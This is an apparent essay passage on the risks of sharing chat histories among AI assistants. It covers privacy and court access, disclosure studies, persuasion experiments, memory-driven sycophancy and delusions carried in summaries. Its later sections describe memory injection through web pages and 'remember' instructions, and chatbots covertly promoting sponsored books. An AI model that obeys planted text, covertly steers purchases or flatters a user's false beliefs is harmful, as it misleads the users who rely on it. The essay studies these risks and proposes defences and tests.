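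The remedy they tried matters more for shared histories. They filtered the memories by how closely each one resembled the user's question. The strictest filter cut the average failure rate on irrelevant memories from 50% to zero, but the models then failed to use helpful memories in 97% of cases, up from 20%. A filter strict enough to keep Colin's divorce out of his letters would probably also exclude his January remark when he asked about tablets. Having another model choose the memories cut failures on irrelevant memories from 50% to 31% and raised failures to use helpful ones from 19% to 27%.

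Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled Americans for *When Disability Disclosure Travels*. One had told an assistant that caregivers prepared things for the morning. After that, whenever it suggested a glass of water before bed, it added a reminder to have them loosen the bottle cap. Another participant did research for clients, and the assistant recorded the clients' affairs as the participant's own. The second kind of error could be serious in a safety record. If Colin asked for advice about a suicidal friend, three assistants might treat him as the one in danger.

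Joining histories can also reveal things that nobody typed. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) offers a benchmark for these latent privacy risks across sessions. Colin never told anyone that he was thinking of suicide, but an assistant with his remark, his question about tablets and his handover notes might infer it. The purpose of sharing for safety is to allow that inference, but it is also the most damaging thing in the record if it is false or the wrong person reads it.

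### Who else can read the chats

Each company that holds Colin's words applies its own rules to them. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five providers train their models on consumer chats unless the user opts out. With at least two of them, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down once overrides the opt-out for the whole conversation. All five let people read some chats for purposes such as safety, quality or support. Gemini's interface displays a warning not to enter anything the user wouldn't want a reviewer to see, and none of the others has one as prominent.

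Retention periods differ even within one company. According to Christakis, reviewed chats can stay on file for up to three years after the user deletes them. One provider may keep a flagged conversation for two years and the scores from its safety classifier for seven. For the last five of those years, the company could have a high risk score for Colin but no longer have the conversation needed to check it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues, examined the policies of six American developers as of May 2025. Some developers kept chats indefinitely, and four appeared to train on children's chats.

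Users are now challenging some of these practices in court. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. In another privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had agreed to terms allowing it to disclose prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)). That may be a good legal defence, but few people will have the terms in mind when they confide in an assistant.

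Sharing a history would create more copies of it. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that a chatbot's software may also log the hidden steps of a conversation, including the memories it looked up. Each time Claude looked something up in Colin's shared history, another copy of that information could end up in Anthropic's logs.

Suppose each of three companies has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year. If Colin's history is split among them, a leak at one exposes about a third of what he has said. If all three hold his full history, any leak exposes all of it, and the chance of at least one leak is about 5.9% (1 − 0.98³). Keeping the history in a single store could bring that chance back to 2%, but only if the assistants that read it kept no copies.

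Court cases can also expose chats. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) summarises a Washington Post review of 12 cases from two years. The chats reached court through phone searches, subpoenas, the exchange of evidence before trial and reports by the company. The Post's article, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), describes a teenage boy who asked ChatGPT what his father had meant by a remark about a settlement, a question that is now in the court filings.

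Telling an AI assistant about legal trouble isn't confidential in the way that telling a lawyer is. In *U.S. v. Heppner*, a New York federal judge ruled in February 2026 that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged. The FBI had found about 31 documents recording them while searching the man's home, so Anthropic didn't have to hand over anything (HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026)). Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) explains that the judge applied ordinary rules of privilege and did not decide that using AI always forfeits it. But the case shows that investigators with a search warrant can seize a copy kept on the user's own device, which is where some supporters of portability prefer to keep it.

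Courts can also stop a company from deleting chats. The Nation (2025) reported that in May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT users' queries. The order came from a copyright dispute that didn't involve most of those users, and it lasted until September. If Colin had deleted a conversation that summer, OpenAI would have had to keep it.

Legal access to chat histories sometimes serves safety. A California judge has ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge killer's conversations with ChatGPT, in the lawsuits that victims, families and British Columbia brought against OpenAI (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The release may let outsiders judge whether OpenAI's staff should have called the police. A lawyer in Colin's divorce could use the same legal power to ask for his chats. At present the lawyer would have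 to find out which assistants he uses and request each history separately. If the assistants shared one history, a single request would be enough.

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, usually doesn't protect what people tell an assistant about their health, though Americans may assume it does. It binds health insurers, billing clearing houses, most doctors and hospitals, and the contractors that handle data for them. A company offering an assistant directly to the public is normally none of these. If Colin told his doctor that he couldn't sleep, HIPAA would cover the doctor's note, but it wouldn't cover the same sentence typed to Claude. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, and California's privacy law gives residents the right to see and delete their data, but neither creates anything like a doctor's duty of confidentiality.

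### How much silence would cancel the gain

Whether sharing histories helps an assistant notice danger depends on two fractions: the fraction of the signs of danger that a person mentions to at least one assistant, and the fraction of those mentioned signs that this particular assistant can see. Their product is the fraction of all the signs that the assistant can see. The percentages below are invented.

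| Arrangement | Signs spoken | Spoken signs visible | Signs the assistant has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, split equally among three assistants | 80% | 33% | 27% |
| Separate, mostly told to one favourite | 80% | 80% | 64% (the favourite) |
| Shared, and people talk as before | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Shared, and people say half as much | 40% | 100% | 40% |

If someone divides their warning signs equally among three assistants, sharing histories would leave each assistant with less information than it has now only if the person disclosed over two-thirds less. If they confide mainly in one assistant, which sees four-fifths of the signs, disclosing a fifth less would cancel that assistant's gain. This second case may be common, since several people in the KAIST diary study had one favourite assistant for both work and private life.

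This arithmetic gives every sign equal weight, which makes sharing look better than it is. A plain statement of a plan, such as the one Sophie Rottenberg made to ChatGPT, can be understood without records from other assistants, and sharing could stop someone from making it. The people who stop disclosing things are also unlikely to be a random sample, because someone who could lose a job, a custody case or their liberty has more reason to keep quiet than someone who has only slept badly.

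A shared history might also lead people to tell an assistant more, if they are tired of starting from the beginning each time. Seven participants in Taheri's study welcomed memory because it spared them from explaining their disability again.

### An experiment with a chatbot that forgets

In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) tested how people respond when a chatbot says it will forget their conversation. They randomly assigned 127 American adults to one of two chatbots. One called itself a friendly stranger and said it wouldn't remember the conversation. The other called itself a friendly companion, said it would remember, and displayed the first chat above the second. Each person had two short chats about a day apart, one about loneliness and lost relationships and the other about things like music and cooking.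 Half of the participants had the emotional chat first.

When the emotional chat came first, people felt more comfortable with the chatbot that forgot (about 5.9 out of 7) than with the one that remembered (5.2). When the chat about hobbies came first, this advantage disappeared. By the second day, people were about equally comfortable discussing loneliness with either chatbot, and they enjoyed that conversation more with the one that remembered (5.7 against 4.8).

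The results on candour don't show that memory makes people hold back. Participants rated their own honesty at 6.6 with the chatbot that forgot and 6.5 with the one that remembered, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the emotional chats, they wrote an average of 86 words to the chatbot that forgot and 73 to the one that remembered. This drop of about 15% is in the direction one would expect if memory inhibited people, but it wasn't statistically significant either.

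The study could have missed a real effect, though. Most people rated themselves almost perfectly honest, which left little room for a difference. Someone who leaves out the worst part can also still feel that everything they said was true. The researchers measured how people felt about disclosing and how much they typed, but didn't read the answers to see what they revealed. One participant who used the chatbot that remembered said they had kept some answers vague. Another, who used the one that forgot, wrote that "it wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info".

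The two chatbots also differed in more than memory. The stranger promised not to judge and the companion promised closeness, so either promise could explain part of the result. Nobody in the study was told that another company would read the chat or that a worrying answer might lead to a warning. Those possibilities would probably matter more to Colin than whether ChatGPT remembers him.

Who would receive the information did matter to the 12 people Taheri and colleagues interviewed. Six said that telling an assistant about a disability was easier than telling people, mostly because it wouldn't judge them. Three thought mainly about the company behind the assistant, and told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted. One participant was quickly rejected for an internship at a company whose assistant they used, and wondered whether someone there had looked at their chats.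 Nothing suggests that anyone did, but suspicion alone can change what a person types.

Taheri and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, in which 60% of respondents said they would rather have an AI than a human read them a sensitive document if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents said so if a technology company would receive the images. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but the drop is far larger than anything in Cox's experiment.

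### What patients keep from their doctors

Medicine has a longer record of people withholding information. *The Double-Edged Sword of Electronic Health Records* (Campos-Castillo and Anthony, 2015) analysed a 2012 national American survey in which 13% of people said they had at some point withheld information from a health professional because of privacy or security concerns. Patients whose doctors used electronic records were more likely to have done so after the analysis accounted for how highly patients rated their care, but not before. A single survey can't prove that electronic records caused patients to withhold information, but the result suggests that good care can hide the effect.

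If 13% of Colin's fellow users stopped mentioning any sign of danger, the spoken share in the table would fall from 80% to about 70%, and sharing would still do better than not sharing. But the 13% figure is for the general public and for any kind of information. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) surveyed two large online samples about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault. Between 40% and 48% of those who had experienced at least one of these had not told their clinician, and embarrassment and fear of judgement were among the main reasons. Many people find assistants less judgemental, which may give assistants an advantage here, but they could lose it if users came to think of every chat as part of a permanent record.

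### What health systems did to keep patients talking

Health systems have tried to reassure patients by giving them some say over sharing. The simplest way is to ask them, but how many take part depends heavily on the default. Australia started its national health record in 2012 as an opt-in system, and after six years only about a quarter of the population had signed up. The government then switched to creating a record for everyone who didn't object, and in 2019 about nine in ten people had one. An opt-in shared history for assistants would probably reach few people in crisis, because they are preoccupied. An opt-out one would reach most of them, including many who didn't know it existed, and the first news story about a leak could make people less candid than asking them at the start would have.

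In the United States, addiction treatment records have their own privacy rule, 42 CFR Part 2. It grew out of laws from the early 1970s, when Congress worried that people would avoid treatment if the police or an employer could find out about it. Covered clinics generally need a patient's written consent before they disclose treatment records. In a genuine emergency, they may tell medical staff without consent, but they must document who received the information and why.

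Doctors complained for years that this kept them from learning about addictions that affected what they could safely prescribe. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services relaxed the rule. A patient can now consent once to all future sharing for treatment, payment and the running of health services, and most health organisations that receive the records can pass them on under HIPAA's looser terms. But no one can use the records against the patient in civil, criminal, administrative or legislative proceedings without the patient's consent or a court order, as before.

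Campaigners for better access to addiction histories often cited Jessica Grubb, who died in 2016 at 30. She was recovering from an opioid addiction when a Michigan hospital sent her home after surgery with a prescription for 50 oxycodone pills. The doctor who discharged her said he hadn't known about the addiction, but according to Joe Manchin, the senator who took up her case, she and her parents had told the hospital. Her death shows how dangerous a missing fact can be, but this one seems to have been lost inside a single hospital rather than hidden by privacy rules.

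Some systems let patients hide parts of their record. Schwartz, Caine and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Preferences in Controlling Access to Their Electronic Health Records*, offered this directly to 105 patients at an Indiana clinic and made it easy to do, and 43% restricted access for at least one member of staff. Nobody seems to have measured well how often hidden entries lead to a missed danger. This is hard to study because researchers would have to open the entries that patients had asked them not to see.

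Hospitals often pair such restrictions with emergency access, which staff call "breaking the glass". A doctor can open a restricted record by giving a reason, and the system logs the doctor's name for later review. This relies on a person who can recognise an emergency and could lose their job for snooping.

### Which of these could work for assistants

The bargain behind Part 2 looks the most promising, because it addresses what people fear without hiding anything from whoever might help them. If Colin knew that no court, employer or insurer could use his safety notes against him, he would have less reason to censor himself. But companies can't offer this protection on their own. Even if OpenAI promises not to volunteer his chats, a judge can order it to produce them. Christakis notes that industry leaders have suggested a legal privilege for sensitive conversations with AI, but argues that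 it makes little sense while the companies reuse and review those conversations so freely.

His own proposal, Sealed Mode, is a version of the hidden section. A provider would offer a separate lane for health and wellbeing, with no training on the chats, no advertising, quick deletion by default and a memory that is never shared with the rest of the assistant. Staff could open a conversation only under set criteria, and would leave a record for auditors. Unlike a temporary chat, the lane could remember the user from one visit to the next.

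But people don't sort their lives this way, as OpenAI found with its separate health space. Colin made his remark about next winter while discussing household costs, so it would not have gone into the sealed lane. A provider could offer to move such a remark there, but the model would first have to detect it.

Breaking the glass has a similar weakness. Suppose Claude could see that a sealed note about Colin existed, but not what it contained. His question about tablets and alcohol is too ordinary to justify opening the note, even though the note would make the question alarming. If Claude could open notes on slight suspicion, the emergency exception would become normal practice. Claude could tell Colin that there is a sealed note about him and ask whether he wants it taken into account. He might refuse, but he would know who was asking and why.

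The log would be the easiest part to carry over. Each time an assistant read from a shared history, Colin could get an entry with the date, the assistant and the passage it used. One of Taheri's participants wanted something similar within a single assistant, which would tell them which earlier remark had prompted a suggestion. If it omitted less than the memory pages in the FORGETMENOT audit, a log would let users check whether their worst suspicions are justified, though it wouldn't prevent misuse.

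### A trial of candour

Researchers could measure the loss of candour with a longer and more realistic version of Cox's experiment. They would run their own assistants, so that what they told participants about sharing was true, and would randomly give each participant one of four notices.

| Notice to the participant | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Only this assistant can read your chats | A separate history |
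| Two other companies' assistants can read your chats | A shared history |
| Other companies get a warning if you seem to be at risk, but not your chats | Warning sharing |
| Other companies' assistants can read your chats, but nobody can use them against you in court | The Part 2 bargain |

The fourth notice would need legal backing. American researchers can get certificates of confidentiality, which protect study data from many court demands. A company running an ordinary product could not rely on one.

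Before the trial, participants would fill in a confidential questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, drinking, debts and medication they had stopped taking. They would then use the assistant however they liked for eight weeks. The main result would be the share of people reporting suicidal thoughts in the questionnaire who then mentioned them to the assistant. People who stopped using the assistant would count as not having told it, because quitting is one way people stop disclosing things. Every group would need the same help from clinicians, starting with anyone whose questionnaire suggested immediate danger.

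Such a trial would be large. If 60% of people with suicidal thoughts told an assistant that didn't share their chats, detecting a fall to 50% among those whose assistant did would take about 390 such people in each group (for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level). If one recruit in 20 had such thoughts, the researchers would have to screen about 7,800 people per group, so they would do better to recruit through clinics and helplines. Studying more common secrets, such as debts and drinking, would give an earlier but rougher answer.

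A fall from 60% to 50% would cut the spoken share by a sixth. With the invented figures above, sharing histories would still be clearly worthwhile for people who confide equally in three assistants, but barely worthwhile for people who tell one assistant most things. The trial would therefore also have to record which other assistants people use and what they tell each one.

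## Whether shared histories make people easier to manipulate

What people confide in an assistant could also help someone influence them. A company with the whole history of Colin, the invented bookkeeper, might work out which arguments would persuade him. An assistant that remembered his beliefs might agree with them when it should question them. An outsider might plant a false entry that several assistants would treat as fact. The most familiar of these fears, that an assistant will persuade people because it knows them well, has less support than one might expect.

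### What personal facts add to persuasion

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025, Nature Human Behaviour) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person spent about ten minutes debating either another participant or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

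With the six facts, GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds of bringing participants closer to its side than a human opponent without them. That means GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. The facts did not detectably help human debaters.

The 81.2% figure combines the effect of personal facts with GPT-4's skill as a debater. Judging the risk from shared histories requires comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them. The original article reported a significant difference, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error. In the corrected analysis, the facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the true benefit could be large or zero.

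A much bigger study in Science, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, who rated their opinions on a 100-point scale. To personalise the arguments, the researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons. In other versions, they also used nine demographic and political facts about the participant to train a model or select its replies.

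Personalising moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average, and no personalisation method added more than one point. Models given only a basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points, and models instructed to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. A company that wanted to change Colin's mind would therefore gain about five times as much from switching to the facts-and-evidence instruction as from using his personal details. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

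The two studies are compatible, because the corrected interval in the debate experiment includes a small benefit, but neither gave a model anything close to months of someone's conversations. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, an earlier experiment, also found no benefit from giving GPT-4 more personal attributes. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accepted that such results might be a lower bound. Their critics, Teeny and Matz, argue that tailoring an argument to someone's age or party works only if that person cares about it, and that personality or moral outlook would be more useful. Colin's chats might show that he is ashamed of owing money and wants to be seen as reliable, which no list of demographic facts would include.

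A long history could also show which arguments had worked on Colin before. *MERIT* (2026) describes a research system designed to persuade the same person repeatedly over several years. The system keeps separate memories of past sessions, the person's current trust and receptiveness, the strategies that succeeded, and how the person makes concessions. If several companies could read and add to such a record, each could learn from the others' failed attempts to sell Colin something.

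### Experiments from 2026

Recent experiments suggest that an assistant can become less persuasive when it reminds people what it knows about them. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an assistant then argued against doing so. For some participants, it explained the same arguments through their job, studies or hobbies. This made it less persuasive, and so did a warm tone with praise and emojis. Combining the two worked better than either alone, but no better than a plain assistant that used neither. In every version, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

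The assistant told people it was explaining things "based on your background", which may have put them off. A commercial product could use the same knowledge without mentioning it.

Personal details also have to be correct to help persuade someone. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised donation appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another, while appeals built on false details consistently did worse than generic ones. A shared history that mixed Colin's details with his wife's might therefore make him harder to persuade.

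*Tailored to you*, by Google DeepMind researchers (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing ordinary memory. In the study, 992 people asked a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The model received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile from a questionnaire for another, and neither for the third. Memory did not make people feel closer to the model or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. People in all three groups felt closer to it as the days passed.

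Two less certain results point the other way. People whose model had memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, and the amount they disclosed grew faster from day to day. If these effects are real, people could disclose more to an assistant that already knows more about them, which would give it still more to remember. But the researchers did not adjust either result for the number of outcomes they examined, and the model was giving advice, not trying to sell anything or win an argument.

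### Advertising inside a conversation

A company doesn't need a long history of the user to sell things through an assistant. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to choose a book through a search page or a chatbot. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to treat as sponsored. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and which.

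| How participants found the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| At the top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| From a chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| From a chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

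Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points, although it had only what they typed in that session. The labels that regulators might require made little difference. The models often presented a sponsored book as a match for the reader's tastes, and people were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the models did this more. Casting doubt on the other books was more strongly associated with sponsored choices. The models chose their own tactics, so these associations don't prove which tactics worked.

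Participants also risked little by picking the wrong novel, whereas Colin might lose a lot by taking the wrong loan. On the other hand, the researchers promoted books at random. A real advertiser could match the product to the person, which the researchers expect would work even better.

A shared history would help most with that matching. An advertiser doesn't need special arguments for Colin if it knows when his rent is due, how much he owes and that he has just separated. If he imports his ChatGPT memory into another assistant, facts he gave for one purpose could reach a company with different advertising rules, which might use them before he has told it anything about money. Jarin and colleagues list targeted advertising among the possible uses of long-term memory and give ChatGPT as an example. Nobody seems to have measured how much more effective imported memory would make an advertisement.

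### Memory that makes an assistant agree

An assistant can mislead someone without anyone intending it. There is stronger evidence that memory makes models agree with users too readily than that it helps models persuade them.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot for two weeks, sending it 90 messages each on average. The researchers then asked five models about ten everyday conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The models answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, or with a short profile based on those conversations. The researchers counted a reply as too agreeable if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

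| Model | Too agreeable with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile did far more damage than the conversations behind it. This is worrying because memory imports often transfer a summary. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the facts. Some models also became more agreeable after reading conversations that contained nothing about the student. The newest model in the test, GPT 5.1, didn't get significantly worse with either kind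 of history, so training may be able to prevent the problem.

Memory can distort factual answers too. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on factual questions with and without a remembered mistake, such as a user's memory of learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the worst affected of three models, fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. In ordinary flattery the model goes along with an opinion the user states, but here the user can ask a neutral question months later and still get an answer biased towards an old belief. That would weaken the method Brooks used to escape his delusion, which was to ask a neutral question in a new chat.

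*PersistBench* also tested 200 neutral questions alongside memories of the user's beliefs or identity. The median model deferred to those memories in about 97% of cases. GPT-5.2 did best, at 59%, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 87.5% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in every case. Like the benchmark's other questions, these were chosen to be hard, so ordinary users would see much lower rates. Filters that removed irrelevant memories helped less here. When a second model chose which memories to pass on, the rate of flattery hardly changed, presumably because the belief was relevant to the question.

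### How a summary could carry a delusion

If Brooks had asked ChatGPT for an exportable summary in the second week of his delusion, the summary might have included the line "Developed chronoarithmics, a mathematical framework with applications to encryption." To the next assistant, this would look like a fact about his work, much like his job in recruitment. The line would leave out that ChatGPT had named the theory, that Brooks kept asking whether any of it was real, and that almost no expert had replied to him.

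*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls this kind of loss "uncertainty laundering", in which the doubts about a weakly supported claim disappear as a system turns it into polished text. A full transcript would at least preserve Brooks's questions.

Some delusions could pass to a new assistant as imported preferences. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) lists three common themes in reported cases: a spiritual awakening or hidden truth, a conscious or godlike AI, and a romance that the user believes the AI returns. The last two involve the assistant, so an import prompt that asks for the user's preferred tone might bring back a pet name, a personality and an instruction to speak as a conscious being. The new assistant could then continue the role without having seen how it began.

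No published study seems to have tested whether one company's assistant adopts a delusion from another's summary. Jain and colleagues gave students' conversations with an OpenAI model to models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, but the students weren't deluded and the test questions were about quarrels. Nicholls and colleagues gave a delusional ChatGPT conversation to other companies' models, with very different results for each, but they used the transcript and not a summary.

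A person can also carry a delusion to a new assistant without importing their chat history. Someone in Brooks's position could describe the theory again. Mehta and colleagues included a separate term in their statistical model for how people's own earlier messages entrench their beliefs. The import would matter most when the user had begun to doubt the theory and wanted a fresh answer. It is also unclear how much illness importing histories could cause. *An Echo Chamber of One* stresses that researchers have not established that chatbots cause psychosis or how common such cases are.

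### False entries from outside

Text from other people can end up in an assistant's memory when a user asks for help with an email, a document or a web page. If that text contains an instruction to remember something, the assistant may follow it as though it came from the user. Microsoft reported in 2026 that companies were using buttons on web pages to plant self-serving entries in assistants' memories. Colin might click such a button on a lender's site to get a summary of its terms, and his assistant might save a note that he trusts this lender. If he asked months later where to borrow money, a recommendation of that lender would look like independent advice.

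Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a system may later retrieve misleading text as if it were legitimate knowledge. By then the original page is gone, along with any clue that the entry came from a seller. They also caution that existing research doesn't show how often this happens in real products. Jarin and colleagues' audit shows that the first step, getting an assistant to store the text, is easy, since pasted text with words such as "remember" made several commercial assistants store more.

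Planted entries could affect safety as well as spending. Someone with a few minutes on Colin's phone could add a note that he exaggerates when he is upset, and an assistant that relied on it might take his next bleak remark less seriously.

A shared store would spread the damage from a planted entry to every assistant that uses it. Suppose each of Colin's three assistants independently has a 5% chance of accepting a planted entry in a given year. With separate memories, the chance that all three have one is about 1 in 8,000 (0.05³). With a single store that all three can write to, one failure affects all three, and the chance rises to about 14% (1 − 0.95³). The 1 in 8,000 figure is too optimistic, because a seller could target every assistant with the same web page. But a shared store would still be no safer than the least careful assistant with permission to write to it.

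If ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all recommended the lender, Colin would probably also think he had three independent opinions, even though they all came from the same planted sentence. But someone who discovered that sentence could delete it once from the shared history instead of searching three memories, provided the assistants had kept no copies.

### Defences and their limits

A memory could label each entry with when it arrived and whether it came from the user, a document, a web page or an assistant's own inference. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend separating evidence from inference and showing conflicting sources instead of quietly reconciling them. In Brooks's case, "ChatGPT called this a breakthrough on 8 May" would be much safer than "developed a breakthrough". Labels can be wrong, though. If a web page's button sends its text through Colin's account, the system may record it as his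 own message. Kasneci and Kasneci therefore want controls outside the model to decide which text the model may treat as instructions.

Models also need to act on the labels. *PersistBench* tested an instruction, refined through repeated testing, that told models never to treat a user's beliefs as fact. The instruction improved the balance between avoiding flattery and using helpful memories, but it didn't eliminate flattery.

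**User review.** If Colin's memory page said that he trusts a lender he has never used, he would probably notice. But in the FORGETMENOT audit, those pages often left out details that the assistants had stored. Jarin and colleagues also cite research in which ChatGPT had created 96% of memory entries without a request from the user, so a careful user would have a lot of unfamiliar text to check. Review offers little protection against a delusion, because the person checking the entry believes it. Brooks, for example, would have approved the line about chronoarithmics.

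A shared store could hold a few confirmed facts, such as allergies and prescriptions, that assistants could read but not change. This would keep out a note about a lender planted through a chat, or an assistant's praise for a theory. It would also keep out Colin's January remark about next winter, so the store would be much less useful for noticing danger. As a compromise, an assistant could add quotations from the user, each with a date and an expiry, and keep them separate from the confirmed facts. Neither design would stop an advertiser from exploiting the confirmed facts.

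If Colin can take his history elsewhere, a company that manipulates him risks losing him, but only if he notices. In the book experiment, only 22.3% of people with the openly persuasive chatbot said they had seen any bias, and people who used the chatbots were more satisfied than those who used search. When the researchers revealed what had happened, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them. Most people still didn't change their choice. Competition would probably discourage manipulation more if independent audits published such results than if users had only their own suspicions to go on.

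Users would also need a way to ask for an answer that doesn't use the shared store, so that one company's assistant could still contradict another's.

### What would show that the added risk is large

Researchers need to measure how much a real history helps an assistant that is already trying to persuade someone. They could repeat the book experiment with volunteers who agreed to share their chats. One chatbot would have no history, a second would have the volunteer's chats from one assistant, and a third would have chats from several. All three would be told to promote the same products. If the baseline is the original experiment's 61.2%, detecting a rise of 10 percentage points would take about 350 people per group, and a rise of 5 points about 1,450 (again for an 80% chance of finding the difference).

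If the shared history added only about one point, as personal facts did in the political study, the danger would come mainly from what companies tell their assistants to do, and keeping histories separate would do little to reduce it. A 10-point rise would be a strong argument against letting any company that sells advertising read a shared history. The researchers would also have to repeat the sales attempts over several weeks, because a system that learns from failure might start weakly and improve. They should record what people choose as well as how they feel. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes studies of charitable giving in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

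For delusions, researchers could use conversations donated by people who have recovered. The original assistant would write an exportable summary, and assistants from other companies would answer a neutral question about the belief with no history, with the summary, with a labelled version of the summary, or with the full transcript. If assistants endorsed the belief much more often with the plain summary than with no history, and labels removed most of the increase, companies would have a practical reason to change their import features. If the summary didn't increase endorsement, this fear would be mostly unfounded for the models tested.

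Planted entries would be the easiest to test. Auditors could put a harmless false fact, such as a favourite bird, on a web page and see which assistants saved it. They could then count how many other assistants picked it up from a shared store and repeated it, and check whether it disappeared from all of them after the user deleted it.
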